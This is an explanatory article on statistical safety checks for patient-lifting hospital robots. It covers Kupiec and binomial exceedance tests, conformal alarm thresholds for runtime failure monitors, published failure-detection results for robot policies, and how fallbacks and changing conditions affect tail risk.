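At the 0.99 level, the chance of at least one exceedance passes one half after 69 runs, which a fleet working around the clock completes in 20 minutes. The daily number of exceedances varies by chance and lies between 36 and 64 on about 95% of days, so 80 in a day is cause for alarm but 60 is not.

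Independence is a strong assumption for robots that share software. A faulty update could cause 1,500 exceedances in one day after weeks with almost none, and the monthly total would be the same as if they had been spread across the month.

A wrongly learned goal affects every run alike, so the way to limit the policy loss is to start with fewer runs. If nurses take a week to notice the error, a trial with 50 runs a day exposes 350 patients, and the full fleet exposes 35,000.

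### Counting exceedances in use

Banks check their VaR estimates by counting the days on which losses exceed them. The economist Paul Kupiec proposed the standard test in 1995, and it works for robots too. If the estimate is right, the number of exceedances $x$ in $n$ independent runs follows a binomial distribution with mean $n(1-\alpha)$. The test compares how well the observed rate $x/n$ and the promised rate $1-\alpha$ explain the count:

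$$LR = 2\left[x\ln\frac{x/n}{1-\alpha} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{\alpha}\right]$$

The statistic is zero if the two rates are equal. If the estimate is right and there are enough runs, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the hospital estimated a 0.95-VaR of 12. It expected 10 of the first 200 lifts on the ward to exceed that value, but 17 did. The first term is $17\ln(0.085/0.05) = 9.02$ and the second is $183\ln(0.915/0.95) = -6.87$. Doubling their sum gives a statistic of about 4.3, so the hospital rejects the estimate. Any count from 5 to 16 would have passed.

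The Kupiec test also rejects estimates for having too few exceedances, which makes sense for a bank that does not want to hold too much capital. This is a problem if the hospital tests an upper confidence bound, because a bound is meant to be too high. If the bound is the highest cost in 59 test lifts, only one later lift in 60 will exceed it on average, and over 200 lifts the test would reject it as too high about 73% of the time. A hospital that worries only about too many exceedances should use a one-sided binomial test instead. With a correct 0.95-VaR, the probability of 17 or more exceedances in 200 lifts is 2.4%, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would already reject at 16.

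The binomial calculation is also better for rare events, where the cut-off of 3.84 is unreliable. At the 0.99995 level the hospital set for falls, the chance of at least one fall in 2,000 lifts is 9.5% and the chance of two or more is 0.5%, so two falls are enough to reject the claim.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the estimate is correct if there are few runs. If a robot exceeds its estimated 0.95-VaR in 8% of lifts instead of 5%, the estimate passes the Kupiec test 57% of the time over 200 lifts, but only 3% of the time over 1,000. Frequent testing makes it more likely that a correct estimate will be rejected. If the hospital tests a new batch of lifts every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of rejecting a correct estimate within a year, so it should divide the permitted false-rejection probability among the planned tests.

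The count does not show whether exceedances are clustered. If ten exceedances in 200 lifts all happened in one night because the camera lens was dirty, the statistic would still be exactly zero. To find clusters, the hospital can check how often one exceedance directly follows another. If each batch of 200 lifts has ten independent exceedances, this should happen about once in every two batches. The count also doesn't distinguish a jolt just above the limit from a broken hip, so the hospital should compare the average cost of the exceedances with the average it expected beyond the VaR.

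The count doesn't include the policy loss, because the loss depends on the nurse's goal, which no sensor measures. A robot can stay within its cost limit for years while skipping a pause it wrongly classified as unimportant. The hospital can gather only indirect evidence of the loss. When a nurse interrupts the robot and does something else, engineers can treat her correction as a new demonstration, update the posterior with it, and recompute the policy loss.

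### Thresholds for alarms during a run

Counting exceedances helps future patients, but helping the current one requires a monitor that can detect a problem during the lift and trigger a fallback, such as lowering the patient back onto the bed and calling a nurse. The monitor computes a failure score at every step and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past examples without assuming any particular distribution of scores. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a simple version. They ran each policy until it had succeeded 19 times and set the threshold to the highest score reached in any of those successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs, so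 the chance that it is the highest and causes a false alarm is 1 in 20.

This is the order-statistic bound again, but the guarantee is weaker because the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. The set they actually have gives only a 62% probability that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Raising that probability to 95% takes 59 successful runs.

A constant threshold doesn't account for how scores change during a task, for example when the gripper closes. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a threshold that varies with time. At each step, it equals the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. They set the margin so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with a chosen probability.

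Both thresholds limit false alarms but provide no guarantee about missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false-alarm target. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore also calibrate with failed runs. They look for thresholds at which, with 90% confidence, the false-alarm rate is at most $a$ and the share of failures caught before they happen is at least $b$. If no threshold meets both targets, the method returns none, which is useful to know before deployment. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets.

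The two targets together show how far staff can trust an alarm. If a share $p$ of all runs fails, the probability that an alarm is genuine is at least

$$\frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)\,a}$$

In these experiments, the lower bound was between 58% and 71%. It falls as failures become rarer. Suppose a fleet makes 5,000 lifts a day with policy B, which drops the patient in 4% of lifts, and the monitor catches 90% of the drops with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor would then raise 180 genuine alarms and 240 false ones a day, so only 43% of alarms would be genuine. With a drop rate of 1%, only 15% would be genuine, and nurses might soon stop responding quickly.

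### Detection rates and delays

Monitors differ mainly in where the score comes from. Xu and colleagues measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector for vision-language-action models, a small network trained on the models' internal features from successful and failed runs of many tasks. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, slightly alter the policy's weights at random and measure how much the altered copies differ in the next actions they predict. Huang and colleagues train a model on successful demonstrations and measure how unusual the latest camera image is, given the preceding images and the commanded movement.

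| Monitor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Simulation; two-armed robot | Balanced accuracy 76%; 74% |
| *SAFE* | Simulation, tasks absent from its training | ROC-AUC 78% |
| Lee and Har | Simulation, objects in new positions | Balanced accuracy 61% to 90% |
| Huang and colleagues | Surgical tasks, wrist camera | 95.6% of failures detected, 2.5% false alarms |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. ROC-AUC is the probability that a failed run has a higher score than a successful one. Guessing gives 50% on both measures. Xu and colleagues averaged the best-performing score in each setting, but an engineer could not have picked that score in advance.

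The surgical result is the most impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper, and the monitor detected 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the natural ones. It raised 2 false alarms in 80 successful runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. With a fixed camera instead of the wrist camera, the same method detected only 46.2% of failures.

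Its alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost its hold on tissue and 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unusual position. A one-second delay may be acceptable when a robot pulls tissue slowly, but a patient who slips out of a robot's grip half a metre above the floor hits the floor in about a third of a second.

Studies that count late alarms as successes make monitors look more useful than they are. *SAFE*'s ROC-AUC uses the highest score in the whole run, including the part after the object has fallen. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. They average the share of failures caught in time over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. On a real robot and an unfamiliar task, *SAFE*'s detector averaged 25% and Podolinsky and colleagues' detector averaged 26%. Raising an alarm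 at the start of randomly chosen runs would average 20%. On familiar tasks, they averaged 45% and 48%, respectively.

A monitor that measures unfamiliarity may raise false alarms over harmless events, such as a person walking past in the background. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes a filter that sends each alarm to a vision-language model, which compares the current image with one from a demonstration and judges whether the difference threatens the task. On a soldering task, this removed false alarms but also a few genuine ones. Such a filter can only cancel alarms, so it cannot catch failures the monitor missed.

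### What a fallback does to the tail

A good monitor can raise a robot's VaR while making the robot safer. Suppose we add a monitor to policy B, and an interrupted lift counts as a loss of 14 because the patient has to wait for a nurse. The good monitor in the table catches 90% of drops in time and has a 5% false-alarm rate. The weak one catches 40% and has a 20% false-alarm rate.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Weak monitor |
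|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 9.84 | 9.50 | 10.54 |
| 0.95-VaR | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.95-CVaR | 25.8 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| 0.99-VaR | 30 | 14 | 30 |

With the good monitor, drops fall from 4% of lifts to 0.4%, but 8.4% of lifts end in an interruption. Because that is more than 5%, the 0.95-VaR rises from 9 to 14. A hospital with a limit of 12 at that level would approve the robot without the monitor and reject the safer version. The 0.99-VaR and the CVaR both fall. The weak monitor also lowers the CVaR, but it raises the mean cost and leaves the 0.99-VaR equal to the cost of a drop.

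The example assumes that interrupting a lift is always safe. In *SAFE*, an alarm leads to aborting the task or handing control to a human, and either may be difficult while the robot is holding a patient in the air. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated automatic corrections, such as nudging the gripper towards a mushroom it was about to miss, but they did not measure how often these work.

A fallback can also work continuously, without an alarm. Han and Zhu gave a standard navigation system a filter that checks every velocity command and replaces any that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. In simulated scenes they designed to provoke near misses with moving obstacles, collisions fell from 46.7% of runs to 3.3%. The filter would have fewer collisions to prevent in ordinary traffic.

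In each case, the relevant VaR is the whole system's, so the acceptance test should run with the monitor on and with nurses who take as long to arrive as they would on a busy ward.

### When conditions change

Conformal thresholds depend on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the joint probabilities. The Kupiec test and the bound from sorted costs also assume that all runs come from the same distribution. New beds, worn gripper pads or heavier patients break these assumptions, and the formulas include no check for this.

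Podolinsky and colleagues found that, on familiar tasks, a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of their experiments, which is unsurprising because the guarantee holds only on average. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the target in at most 21%. Thresholds calibrated for both kinds of error met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the experiments in which the method returned a threshold. That is much better, but 14 experiments give only a rough estimate, and the method has no guarantee for new tasks.

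The monitor's errors are often false alarms. When Xu and colleagues gave a robot a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds set from ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better. But a hospital can collect such runs only after it notices the change, and until then the robot operates with the wrong thresholds.

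Engineers can prepare a failure detector for changes they expect. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trained and calibrated *SAFE*'s detector with additional runs that included clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions. With one policy on a real robot, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of failures detected, from 0.41 to 0.54. But flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because the policy failed so often under the new conditions. With a second policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for flagging every run. When a robot fails in most runs, engineers should withdraw it, because a better monitor adds little.

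A rise in alarms can reveal a change before many patients are harmed. With the good monitor, policy B triggers about 17 alarms in 200 lifts but drops only one patient. If the number of alarms rises to 40, the hospital can apply the binomial test to it, restrict the robot to the rooms and patients it was tested on, and find out what changed. A retrained policy or a new alarm threshold also needs a new acceptance test, even if the ward has stayed the same, because the earlier lifts came from a different system.
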